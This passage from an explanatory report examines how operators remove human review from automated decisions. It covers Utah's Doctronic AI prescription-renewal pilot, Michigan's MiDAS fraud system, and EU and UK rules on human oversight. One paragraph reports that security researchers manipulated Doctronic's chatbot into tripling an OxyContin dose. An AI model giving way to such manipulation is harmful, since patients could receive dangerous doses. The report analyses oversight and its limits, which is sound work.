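The original list has 192 drugs, including statins, blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, inhalers, contraceptives and vitamins. The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests as exclusions. The last exclusion is not strict, since the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, although the memorandum notes that recent kidney tests are relevant to it.

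To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the label or bottle. The system checks the photograph against Surescripts, a record of what pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that were due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves the renewal. Doctronic's *Prescription refills* gives the price of a renewal as $4.

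The system must escalate a case to a doctor licensed in Utah if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts, if the case falls outside the guidelines, or if the patient's condition suggests a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point.

Surescripts doesn't show test results or new diagnoses, so the system may not learn that a patient has developed kidney disease unless the patient mentions it. The office considered requiring access to health records but instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share them, because many people have no regular doctor (22% of adults in Utah, by one estimate). It also argued that the existing human check is often weak, since covering doctors approve requests from a queue with little individual review and Utah's pharmacists can already supply an emergency 30-day refill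 without the prescriber's approval. But the office acknowledges that precise national data on how closely doctors look at renewals are limited, so it is unclear how good a check the system would replace.

### Who pays for a wrong renewal

Under the agreement, injured patients can still sue Doctronic, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the two state bodies. The company has also bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI, according to IT Brief UK.

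Doctronic's terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200. If a court had enforced the cap for a $50,000 injury, Doctronic would have paid for 0.4% of the harm, and under the cost rule it would have had almost no financial reason to escalate anything. In May 2026 the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists updated terms among the improvements to the pilot.

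Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who sits on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled the question, mostly because nobody has brought it before them.

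### The schedule for ending review

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Only phase one has a human checkpoint, because in phase two the patient may already have the drug when a doctor reads the case.

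The signed agreement requires doctors to check renewals for 250 patients in total, but early reports described a stricter schedule. Fortune (2026) and IT Brief UK both reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement lists nine classes, so that would mean 2,250 checked renewals before the system worked alone in all of them.

The state made this schedule binding, but the numbers come from Doctronic's proposal, which the agreement includes as an appendix. Doctronic has a financial reason to want a short first phase. If a doctor's time costs $120 an hour, two minutes of review use up the whole $4 fee.

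The agreement also lists what to measure in each phase, but it sets no passing threshold, so the state has to judge whether the results are good enough. The measures for phase one are the share of requests that the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Only the second measure has much to do with safety. The state can cancel the agreement at any time.

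### What 250 patients can show

If doctors checked 250 renewals and found no errors, the state could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 1.2%, by the method in the section on automated raters. But the system will escalate some of the 250 patients. In the first five months it recommended renewal in 72% of cases, which would be about 180 of 250. If doctors found no errors in those 180 renewals, the limit would rise to about 1.7%.

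Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of people could use the system in its first year. Even at an error rate of 1.2%, 10,000 renewals could include 120 wrong ones. Many would do little damage, as when a patient gets another 90 days of an antacid they no longer need. But renewing apixaban, a blood thinner, for someone with signs of internal bleeding could be fatal. If one wrong renewal in 50 caused a serious injury, 10,000 renewals could cause two or three such injuries, while a batch of 250 would have only about a 6% chance of causing one. It would take about 30,000 renewals without a serious injury to show that the rate of such injuries was below one in 10,000.

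The dangerous drugs also make up a small part of the list. Five of the 192 prevent blood clots. If patients requested every drug equally often, six or seven of the first 250 renewals would be for one of these five, and seven renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 35%. Under the schedule that Fortune reported, a record without errors would have been compatible with a rate of at most 1.2% in each class.

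The later phases add useful evidence. If the next 1,000 patients were also free of errors, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to about 0.24%. In phase three, doctors still review a random sample. At 10,000 renewals a month, they would read 500 to 1,000, enough to notice a rise in common errors but not in rare ones.

Failing to renew a prescription also does harm. The office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, a Doctronic founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A patient who would otherwise go without treatment may benefit from a system even if it makes some mistakes. But about three months after the launch, the office reported on its *Doctronic AI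 Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

### The evidence so far

Doctronic's proposal relied on a study, co-written by both of the company's founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations by telephone or video. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. These results show some medical competence in urgent care, which deals mostly with new, short-term problems. Renewing a prescription is a different task because it depends on how a long-term condition has changed since somebody last examined the patient.

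The results from the first five months of the pilot are more relevant. Applied to 1,000 requests, the published percentages work out as follows.

| System's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved without more information | 22 |
| Escalate | Doctor agreed | 193 |
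| Escalate | Doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97%. For the other 3%, the doctors wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and might have approved the renewals once they had it, so these cases are not proven errors. But phase one still does not support a 1.2% limit on the error rate, because that limit requires every renewal to have been clearly correct. If five of 180 renewals were wrong, the true error rate could be nearly 6%.

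The 97% figure also makes the system look better than it is. A second doctor reviewed the cases that the first had questioned, which can only raise the rate of agreement. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a symptom it had failed to ask about. The state makes a better argument in its slides, that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The state has also started an independent evaluation.

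The most likely way to reduce human checks is to cut the 87 overly cautious escalations. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. TechTarget reports that the state welcomed the caution and wrote of reducing it, "we aren't rushing to see that happen". Removing all 87 would cut escalations from 28% of requests to 19%, but the system would have to distinguish them from the 193 that doctors thought justified. The tuned system would also be less cautious than the one doctors had checked, and the agreement does not restart the count of 250 after such a change.

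### Fixed rules and the system's own uncertainty

These conditions rely little on uncertainty estimates. The agreement requires escalation when a case's complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", and Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that the system escalates any case that triggers "uncertainty flags". But the agreement gives no values for the thresholds and doesn't require anyone to test the system's calibration. The other main conditions are fixed rules, such as the drug list, the maximum length of a renewal and the number of patients in each phase. Review before dispensing ends for every drug at once, even if the system's uncertainty is high for some of them.

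The state added more fixed rules after members of its medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs. In May the office proposed taking flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, off the list of drugs the system can renew, and according to the slides, one drug has been removed. For apixaban and two other drugs that prevent clots, the office proposed asking patients about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned surgery. Patients who answered "yes" to any question would be sent to a doctor, however high the system's confidence that renewal was safe. If patients answer correctly, this would protect against mistakes the system makes with high confidence.

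Fixed rules protect patients only from risks that someone thought to write a rule for. The clotting questions don't cover ticagrelor, which is on the list and also raises the risk of bleeding. The office proposed requiring a blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic, but not for hydrochlorothiazide, a closely related drug on the same list.

### Objections and present status

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on 20 April calling for the programme's immediate suspension. They had learned of the programme only after it went live, and argued that every refill needs a clinical decision about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. The state refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that the pilot was already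 safe because a doctor reviewed every decision. That answers the objection for phase one, but the board was worried about what would follow. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote in June that agreement with doctors does not by itself show that the system is safe to work alone. The College wants independent evidence on whether the system misses clinically significant problems, and opposes any move to autonomous renewals until that evidence exists.

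Security researchers at Mindgard manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). The state replied that the pilot blocks the dispensing of controlled drugs and that its safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. It had received no reports of serious safety incidents in the first three months, when doctors were still checking every renewal.

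In July The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch, although that phase needs only 250 patients. Either few people had used the service or the state wanted more evidence than the minimum. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic as one of four such pilots in the state. Another, run by Legion Health, renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, and a doctor also checks its first 250 requests. *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (TechSpot, 2026) describes a one-year Utah programme that goes beyond renewals and lets AI prescribe for mild to moderate acne without direct human oversight.

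Doctronic's original 12-month waiver ended on 24 October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, so this waiver can't last beyond October 2027.

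## Michigan's fraud system: human review removed with no estimate of uncertainty

Utah made doctors check every renewal at the start of its trial. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further in removing human review, and with less preparation. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people guilty of fraud and demand money from them, in most cases with no human check. MiDAS applied fixed rules and did not estimate how likely a finding was to be wrong. The mainframe system it replaced had required human review, according to Charette in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*.

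### From a wage mismatch to a fraud finding

MiDAS compared claimants' records with the wages their employers reported. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, a discrepancy triggered an automatic questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post. If they didn't reply, the software recorded that they had deliberately misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional. The software made these findings with no way to judge intent, which fraud depends on.

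The agency created many of the discrepancies itself. When it had only an employer's quarterly wage total, it spread the total evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter would appear to have worked all 13 weeks at $500 a week. The agency found that Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, had earned exactly $733.45 in every week of a three-month period.

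MiDAS then issued two notices with the same title and form number, and a list of overpayments. The notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the claimant had lied. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* reports that some claims dated back to 2007 and that the agency often wrote to old addresses. Claimants who didn't appeal within 30 days received a demand for the benefits, interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If they didn't pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages. It charged Patti Jo Cahoo a penalty of $28,380 on benefits of $7,095.

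### The state's review of its findings

In August 2017 the state finished reviewing the fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. The table uses figures from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The numbers of reversals are calculated from its percentages.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
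|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | About 44,100 |

Many accounts, including *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), give a 93% error rate for the 40,195 fraud findings made by software alone. That figure comes from an earlier, partial review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The review covered 22,427 cases, according to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database. If those cases are among the 40,195, the state reversed about 75% of the others, which brought the overall rate down to 85%.

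Some claimants still owed money after their fraud findings were reversed. The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. MiDAS had therefore often identified a real overpayment but wrongly labeled it fraud, and the fraud finding carried the penalty.

### Did investigators make the difference?

Some or all of the gap between 85% and 44% may reflect differences between the two groups of cases rather than the value of human review. Suppose 90% of fraud findings based only on a wage mismatch are wrong, compared with 30% of those based on an employer's detailed complaint. If wage mismatches made up 92% of the software-only cases and 23% of the investigators' cases, the error rates would be 85% and 44% even if the investigators had no effect on accuracy.

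The comparison could also understate how many wrongful findings investigators prevented, because the review covered only cases that ended in a finding of fraud. The 22,589 therefore exclude anyone an investigator cleared. If both groups had started with the same share of wrongly suspected people, 85 of every 100 people sent to an investigator would have been wrongly suspected. Investigators would have had to clear about 73 of those 85 to bring the error rate among the remaining findings down to 44%.

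That seems unlikely, since the court found that staff could decide cases using the same decision rules as the software. Those rules required a finding of fraud when a claimant didn't reply. Investigators also worked from the same wage data. In an interim count of cases with some staff involvement, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Differences between the cases therefore probably explain much of the gap.

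It is also unclear how much humans were involved in some cases. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another of the five claimants. But the records show "batch", the label for an automatic step, beside each stage of the decision. The stages followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

Kohl, who represented accused claimants, told Michigan Public (2020) that wrongful accusations fell dramatically after agency workers began reviewing the cases its computer flagged. This is better evidence for human review, although the agency also changed its leadership, training and policies in those years.

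### Savings, penalties and warnings

Michigan had strong financial reasons to automate. Its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. One aim of MiDAS was to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff. Charette reports that the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold, and that income from fraud cases and fines raised the agency's funds from about $3 million to more than $69 million in just over a year.

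Unlike the operators in earlier sections, which bear little of the harm from their errors, Michigan for a time made money from its errors. If the agency wrongly accused someone of fraud over a $1,000 overpayment, it could demand the $1,000 plus a penalty of up to $4,000. Reviewing the case would have taken staff time and might have lost the agency the penalty, and under the cost rule, an operator that gains from its errors never escalates a case to human review.

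This doesn't prove that the state set out to profit. Ho and colleagues consider that somewhat unlikely, and point instead to the money that went to the contractors who built the $47 million system. One contractor, CSG Government Solutions, urged the agency to end a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, but it also recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed. That review would still have favoured the software, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with it.

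The agency also had warnings from inside. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". In August 2015 the director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, switched off the automatic findings after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often, according to a 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The next month, the U.S. Department of Labor told her that an automated system may not decide that someone has committed fraud. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules.

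By then, some claimants had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. One of Kohl's clients, a disabled veteran who had received $8,946 in benefits, faced a further $43,846 in penalties. The agency took Grant Bauserman's tax refund in June 2015 even though he had protested in time against its demand for $19,910. Three months later, it accepted that he had been eligible for the benefits and had misled nobody, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

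### The lawsuits

The first federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in early 2017 with an agreement to suspend collection and review the findings. The agreement also included safeguards to ensure that claimants were told of an accusation and had time to respond, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified, and cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%.

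Bauserman's class action in the state courts took much longer. The agency argued that claimants had sued too late and that the state constitution gave them no right to damages. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the time limit ran from the first seizure of a person's money, which restricted the case to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. In 2022 the court held, 4–3, that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process.

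The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a court gave final approval in January 2024. Of the 8,205 people eligible, 3,206 filed claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*. They got back the $5.16 million the state had taken from them, shared another $3 million equally, and could receive more for hardship, and lawyers received about $6.6 million in fees, according to WXYZ's *3,000 Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*.

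Claimants had less success against individuals and companies. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), a federal appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors because the remaining claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law. The contractors paid $180,000 in a federal settlement, according to Ho and colleagues.

The state had separately promised more than $20.8 million in refunds after its own review, but these only returned money it had collected. The $20 million settlement comes to about $450 for each of the 44,100 reversed findings, and the state paid it more than eight years after ending the automatic decisions. Some claimants were still paying when Kohl wrote in 2024, because the agency treated findings as final if nobody had appealed in time.

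### What a confidence score would have changed

Michigan removed human review without measuring how often the software was wrong, so operators may remove it even when they have no uncertainty estimate. Pressure to save money was enough, much as tedium was enough for programmers to bypass their coding agents' approval prompts. Better estimates may still lead more cautious operators to remove checks, as in breast screening, where programmes want evidence first. One notorious failure can't show how often operators automate without such evidence, but it does support the rival view's premise that some will. For those operators, an honest estimate could be an improvement.

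If MiDAS had given each finding a calibrated probability of fraud and sent everything below 98% to a person, at least 34,000 of its 40,195 software-only findings would have had human review. Only 15% of those findings survived the later review, so calibrated scores would have averaged about 15%, and no more than about 15% of the findings could have scored 98% or higher. The agency could also have abstained from deciding on fraud and asked only for the overpaid benefits, which would have needed fewer investigators. In either case, an unanswered questionnaire would have been a reason for doubt, because it left the agency knowing less about the claimant's intent.

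A badly made score could have had the opposite effect, because managers could have cited it as proof that the system worked. During the MiDAS period, appeals settled only 4,955 fraud cases, while 62,784 findings went unappealed. If the agency had counted a finding as wrong only when a claimant won an appeal, its measured error rate would have been at most 7%. A score calibrated to those labels would have averaged at least 93% confidence, although the state later reversed 70% of the unappealed findings.

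A score could also have accurately measured the likelihood of overpayment without measuring the likelihood of fraud. MiDAS might have assigned a 99% probability to an overpayment that did occur, without any evidence that the person lied. Bad data would have added another problem, because a model given wages of $500 for every week can't detect that the agency averaged them. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also show a fault in importing data, which meant that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed.

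The agency could have discovered the problem without any score. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020) proposes that public agencies have people decide a random sample of cases and compare their decisions with the software's. It takes hundreds of cases to show that an error rate is below 1%, but far fewer to detect one of 85%. A random sample of ten software-only findings would have had a 99% chance of including at least six wrong ones. But reviewers would have had to contact the claimants and ask about intent, because applying the agency's own rules again would have reproduced the errors.

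California later had a similar problem with a fraud-detection system that the company Pondera built for the state's unemployment agency in December 2020. The agency stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that the system flagged as potentially fraudulent, and about 600,000 of them turned out to be legitimate, according to Ho and colleagues. The state had reason to act quickly because fraud was a serious problem during the pandemic, but it stopped the payments before establishing which claims were genuine, so legitimate claimants went without money while they waited.

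## European and British rules on human review

The US Department of Labor told Michigan that software may not decide by itself that someone has committed fraud. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a broader rule. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

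The rule has three exceptions. An operator may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. None of these depends on accuracy, so an operator can't avoid the rule by showing that its software is wrong in only 0.1% of cases. An operator that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

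The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide the same rights, including human intervention. The law must also require the operator to use appropriate statistical methods and minimise the risk of errors. Accuracy is therefore required in addition to human intervention and can't replace it. The GDPR's preamble allows countries to authorise automated decisions for detecting fraud, so an EU country could in principle run a system with the same purpose as Michigan's, but only with these safeguards.

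### The SCHUFA judgment

*OQ v Land Hessen* concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked to see her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its clients made the decisions.

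If the CJEU had accepted that SCHUFA was not making a decision, nobody would have had to explain the score to OQ, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court held instead that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. In that case, Article 22 prohibits the scoring unless an exception applies, and SCHUFA has to give the person meaningful information about the logic involved.

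The ruling relies on a German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, it is less clear that a score would count as a decision if banks did not follow it so closely. A score that lenders weighed against many other facts might therefore fall outside the rule. But Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the ruling as covering the whole process, so that a decision can count as automated even if a bank employee has real power to depart from the score.

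### A lender that escalates only the hard cases

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications. Its software is confident about 800 of them, and it approves 600 of those and refuses 200. A loan officer decides the remaining 200 applications. If 1% of the software's approvals and 1% of its refusals are wrong, it wrongly refuses two people.

Article 22 protects each person separately. The officer's review of the hard cases does not protect the 200 people whom the software refused, because nobody looked at their applications. The lender needs an exception for those decisions, however low its average error rate.

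The lender could instead let the software approve applications and send every refusal to the officer, who would then read 400 applications instead of 200. Approvals also have legal effects, so the lender would still need an exception for them, but few applicants would contest an approval. The extra 200 applications would be refusals the software was confident about, and only two of them would be wrong. At $2 a review, the lender would pay at least $200 for each error found. The law therefore encourages reviews that find few errors, and reviewers who rarely find one have less reason to stay alert.

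The SCHUFA judgment could also apply to the hard cases if the officer sees the software's recommendation and nearly always follows it. Frequent agreement doesn't prove the officer is careless, though, because a strict escalation threshold sends many correct recommendations to review. To tell careful review from automatic agreement, somebody would have to give the officer some cases with known errors, as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

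### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of systems rather than individual decisions. Its rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, credit scoring and public services, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers (the companies that develop the systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

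- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely

They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and context. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so for some systems it may be enough to have someone who watches and can intervene. Oxipit says Dutch law and the AI Act require a doctor in Leiden to validate each X-ray report, but Article 14 contains no such rule.

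The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each wrongly confirmed 10% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, only 1% of false matches would pass both. The true figure would probably be higher, because a close resemblance could fool both people. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to arrest or deportation, EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement if they consider it disproportionate.

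Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. For Annex I products, the Commission may limit the Act's oversight rules where other EU laws already give equivalent protection.

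A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation doesn't specify whether lowering an escalation threshold counts as a significant design change. If lowering the threshold doesn't count, an operator could remove most of the human review from an older system without bringing it under Article 14.

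Even when it applies, the duty concerning automation bias will be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single bad decision rarely proves bias, so courts would probably rely on experts, who might look for signs such as very short times between decisions. The Act places the duty on the provider, although the bias also results from workload, training and working conditions, which the deployer (the organisation using the system) controls. Deployers have a separate duty to choose competent overseers and support them. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific requirements for human involvement, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

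Uncertainty estimates could help a provider comply with Article 14 by showing the overseer which outputs to doubt. Used this way, the estimates guide human review rather than replace it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that providers may have an incentive to display this uncertainty, and warn that overseers could then reject too many correct outputs. But complying with Article 14 doesn't satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank could train its staff about automation bias, and its decisions could still count as automated under Article 22 if the staff followed the score in almost every case.

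The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments came into force in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Britain's Act of 2025

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but has now replaced it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* permits solely automated decisions in most cases if the operator provides safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't cover earlier decisions, as the lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

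The operator must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These rights resemble those in the GDPR, but the operator no longer needs one of the three exceptions first. The new provisions set no maximum error rate, so they permit automation without a human check even if the software is wrong in 10% of cases, although other data protection duties still apply.

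Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, including health data. A British hospital that wanted software to clear mammograms without human review would probably need each patient's explicit consent, or a legal or contractual basis together with a substantial public interest.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains this phrase in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, a trained person with the authority to change the outcome should consider the relevant facts in every case before the decision takes effect. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, and neither do occasional spot checks, because they would leave some decisions unchecked.

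On this reading, a lender that escalates a fifth of its cases to human reviewers is making automated decisions in the other four fifths, as it would be under EU law. Sorting the cases can also be an automated decision. The ICO's *What is ADM?* gives the example of a system that triages patients by predicted risk without meaningful human involvement.

The ICO also distinguishes a system that evaluates a person from one that only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Michigan's software would probably count as making decisions even though it applied fixed rules, because it analysed people's wages and answers and classified them as having lied.

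In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most of the employers the regulator questioned about recruitment software thought that it only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In one case study, the software rates candidates green, amber or red. The manager reads the green applications, may read some amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Although the manager presses the button in every case, the ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated. This is selective prediction with an informal threshold that depends on how much a busy manager reads.

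Employers in this position must either review every candidate properly or provide the safeguards. This gives them a reason to exaggerate the human role, because an employer that can claim meaningful involvement in every decision doesn't have to provide the safeguards. A token reviewer could then leave candidates worse off than if the employer had openly automated the decision, because they would get no real review beforehand and have no right to one afterwards.

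Human intervention comes after the decision and only when the person asks for it. The ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), gives operators a month to respond, or three months for complex requests. Many people never ask, and in Michigan most of the wrong fraud findings were never appealed. The British duty to explain each decision should help, since Michigan's notices didn't say why the agency thought the claimant had lied.

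The ICO recommends tracking how often reviewers change decisions that people challenge. This rate is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure the overall error rate, because the people who challenge decisions are not a random sample. A random audit would measure the overall error rate, but under the draft guidance it doesn't count as human involvement or human intervention.

Parts of this could change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and the law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, expected final guidance later in the year, followed by a statutory code. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, stating what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement. They might use this power to require stricter review or to accept lighter review.

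The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* already uses a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives a human no "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them, so having a reviewer who could intervene but never does would be enough to keep a decision out of that category.

### Does mandatory review work?

The best-known critique, Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examines 41 policies that restrict solely automated decisions, stress human discretion or require meaningful human input. He argues that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. The policies may also do harm, because an agency can adopt a faulty system and point to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

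Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports the first point. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and the remote worker in Austin gave a Waymo a wrong answer about a school bus. The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* adds that people who trust a system more are less likely to notice its failures, so a more accurate system is harder to supervise. Article 14 names automation bias, so the post is wrong to say that the article ignores such problems, but making reviewers aware of the bias may not prevent it.

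Other evidence shows that human review can work. In the British trial of chest X-ray software, radiologists caught clinically significant findings that the software missed. They wrote their reports without the software's influence, whereas the testers approved actions that an agent had already proposed. Green's evidence is therefore stronger against review in which people approve a machine's answer than against review in which they reach their own answer first.

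Laux and Ruschemeier partly answer this kind of criticism. They argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so warning reviewers about automation bias would not be enough if they continued to accept bad outputs. Employers can reduce workloads, train staff and select people who are less prone to the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest that lawmakers may prefer human mistakes to a shift of power from people to machines. This position is coherent, but it harms the people whom a reviewer wrongly refuses.

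Another reply is that catching errors is only part of a reviewer's job. A reviewer can also listen to facts that aren't in the data and take responsibility for the result. A claimant in Michigan who had misunderstood a question needed to explain that to someone, and a more accurate comparison of wage records would not have given them the chance. This is a good argument for human intervention on request, but a weaker one for having someone read every file beforehand, since that person may never speak to the claimant.

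Green proposes conditions on using the algorithm rather than simply removing the reviewers. An agency would first have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest something close to Green's requirement for evidence. They say the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight scheme for automation bias, though they expect lawmakers to find this too expensive. Testing can be fairly cheap where errors are easy to plant, as in a queue of loan applications, but it is much harder where nobody agrees on the right answer, as in many hiring decisions.

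### Disclosure, audits and liability

The law could require operators to disclose their escalation thresholds and the share of cases they escalate, instead of requiring human review in every case. Seven companies refused to give Senator Markey comparable figures for their vehicles. The GDPR gives individuals a right to information about the logic behind a decision, but that right doesn't oblige operators to publish an escalation rate.

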